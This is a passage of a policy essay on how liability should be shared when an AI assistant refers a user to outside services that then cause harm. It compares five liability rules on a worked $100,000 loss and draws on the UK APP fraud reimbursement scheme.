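- **Disputes between firms.** Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* notes that there is no formal way to resolve a disagreement over whether a victim should have been reimbursed. The sending firm decides, and the receiving firm gets a bill for half.
- **Passing on the cost.** Grant Thornton adds that payment firms serving businesses often charge the cost to their customers, which removes their reason to improve.
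- **Extra friction.** Firms now question or delay more payments, mainly risky ones, but use of Faster Payments has continued to grow.
- **Pressure on small firms.** Most firms could absorb the cost, but for one the rise in reimbursements equalled 2.6% of revenue. Some people in the industry fear that firms will stop serving riskier customers.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that two widely predicted problems, firms leaving the market and customers becoming reckless, have not appeared. The regulator is defending its own policy, but Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of either problem. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026, which may lead to clearer guidance on careless customers, and a decision for May 2027.

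Payments are an easier case than injuries. Both firms can see how much money the victim sent, whereas someone would have to decide how much of the woman's hospital stay resulted from the lack of a timely warning. More than 99% of reimbursable scam claims are below the £85,000 limit, but a similar limit on injury claims would undercompensate the people hurt most badly. A fixed split would therefore make more sense for routine losses, such as a cancellation fee for an appointment that two agents both booked.

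### The worked case under all five rules

In the earlier example, the woman lost $100,000, and A was 50% at fault, B 30% and the bankrupt C 20%. Assume that C also has no insurance. For the contract rule, also assume that B has promised to indemnify A for every claim brought by a user whom A sends to B, and that the law otherwise gives the woman a separate claim against each vendor for its share.

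| Rule | Woman receives | A bears | B bears | Woman loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, with B indemnifying A | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| A pays first, then recovers by fault | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Shares of fault | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Each liable for the whole | $100,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| Equal split, each paying her directly | $66,667 | $33,333 | $33,333 | $33,333 |

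Someone has to absorb C's unpaid share under every rule. Under shares of fault, the woman absorbs it, and she is the only one who had no say in whether C joined the chain. When A pays first, A absorbs it, although B brought in C. This seems hard on A, and the law could instead let A recover C's share from B, on the principle that whoever delegates a task is responsible for the company it chose. A and B would then each bear $50,000.

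The figures for joint liability assume that the law divides C's share between A and B in proportion to their fault. Otherwise, the split would depend on whom she sued. A would bear $70,000 and B $30,000 if she collected everything from A, but each would bear $50,000 if she collected everything from B.

The contract produces the strangest result because B bears 80% of the loss with only 30% of the fault. A, which made the largest mistake, pays nothing and so has no financial reason to fix its summaries. If B could not afford the $80,000, A would still have to pay its own share.

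An equal split leaves the woman worst off, because C's unpaid share is larger than under the other rules. The British version avoids this by having one firm pay the victim in full. If A paid, she would receive $100,000, and A would ultimately bear $66,667 and B $33,333.

These results also depend on which company is insolvent. If only A were insolvent, she would get nothing under a rule that let her claim only from A, $50,000 under shares of fault, and the full $100,000 under joint liability. Joint liability protects her best, because she loses out only if none of the companies can pay, while a duty to pay first mainly gets her the money sooner. The two rules work well together, since A could pay her promptly, with B and C liable to her for the whole loss if A did not.

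When the records are good, it seems fairest to base the final division of the loss on each vendor's share of fault. A vendor that cannot produce its own records should have to prove that its share was small. If the loss were split equally instead, A would gain by losing its logs, because its part would drop from a half to a third.

### Whether liability would discourage referrals

A vendor that may have to pay for bad handoffs might hand off fewer users. Suppose one handoff in 100,000 leads to a loss like the woman's. The expected loss is then $1 per handoff, of which A would bear about 50 cents under shares of fault, or 70 cents if it paid first and could never recover C's part. That would hardly matter to a vendor that earns a commission of several dollars, but one that earns nothing from referrals might stop offering them, even though most users benefit.

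A's alternative to handing the woman off matters just as much. If A keeps her and coaches her itself, it is liable for all the harm its coach causes. If that coach is as risky as B's service, A's expected cost rises to the full $1, so liability alone gives A no reason to keep her. If A's coach is much safer, keeping her is the better outcome anyway.

The rule would do more damage if A could avoid liability by refusing to discuss sleep at all or, as under the acceptance rule, by signposting. It should therefore not impose much more liability on A for a careful transfer than for a bare link. In a loose parallel, some fraud appears to have moved to payments that the British scheme does not cover.

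The British evidence on firms' own behaviour is mildly reassuring, because the firms kept processing more payments after they became liable. But moving money is their main business, so they could not give it up to avoid the cost. Sending users elsewhere is a sideline for a general AI assistant, and its vendor could drop it with little loss of revenue.

Vendors may also keep some users to themselves when responsibility is hard to transfer. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that in such cases companies will keep the part of a service that carries responsibility in-house and let outside agents use only the simpler parts. A legal software company might let any agent use its citation checker but keep the final sign-off within its own system. Similarly, an assistant's vendor might send bookings to outside companies but build its own health service. Fewer handoffs could then go wrong, but users would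 have fewer services to choose from.

The services A still referred users to would probably be large, because A would prefer partners that could repay it. A small sleep coach might struggle to buy enough insurance even if its advice were better. Hydari and Muzaffar expect this kind of barrier to ease as certification and insurance develop. They cite automated investment advice in the United States, which operated under the existing rules for investment advisers while regulators clarified what they expected of it.

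To reward good referrals, lawmakers could meanwhile exempt a vendor from paying for other companies' mistakes if it had checked that the receiving service was suitable and insured, passed on the facts that mattered for safety, and waited for the receiver to accept the user. The vendor would still pay for its own mistakes. In the worked case, A would not have qualified, because it never told B about the antidepressant. If it had, the woman would have claimed from B for B's mistakes, and B's insurance would have been available to cover the claim. Vendors might treat these conditions as a formality, so a court should be able to examine whether the vendor really checked the receiving service.
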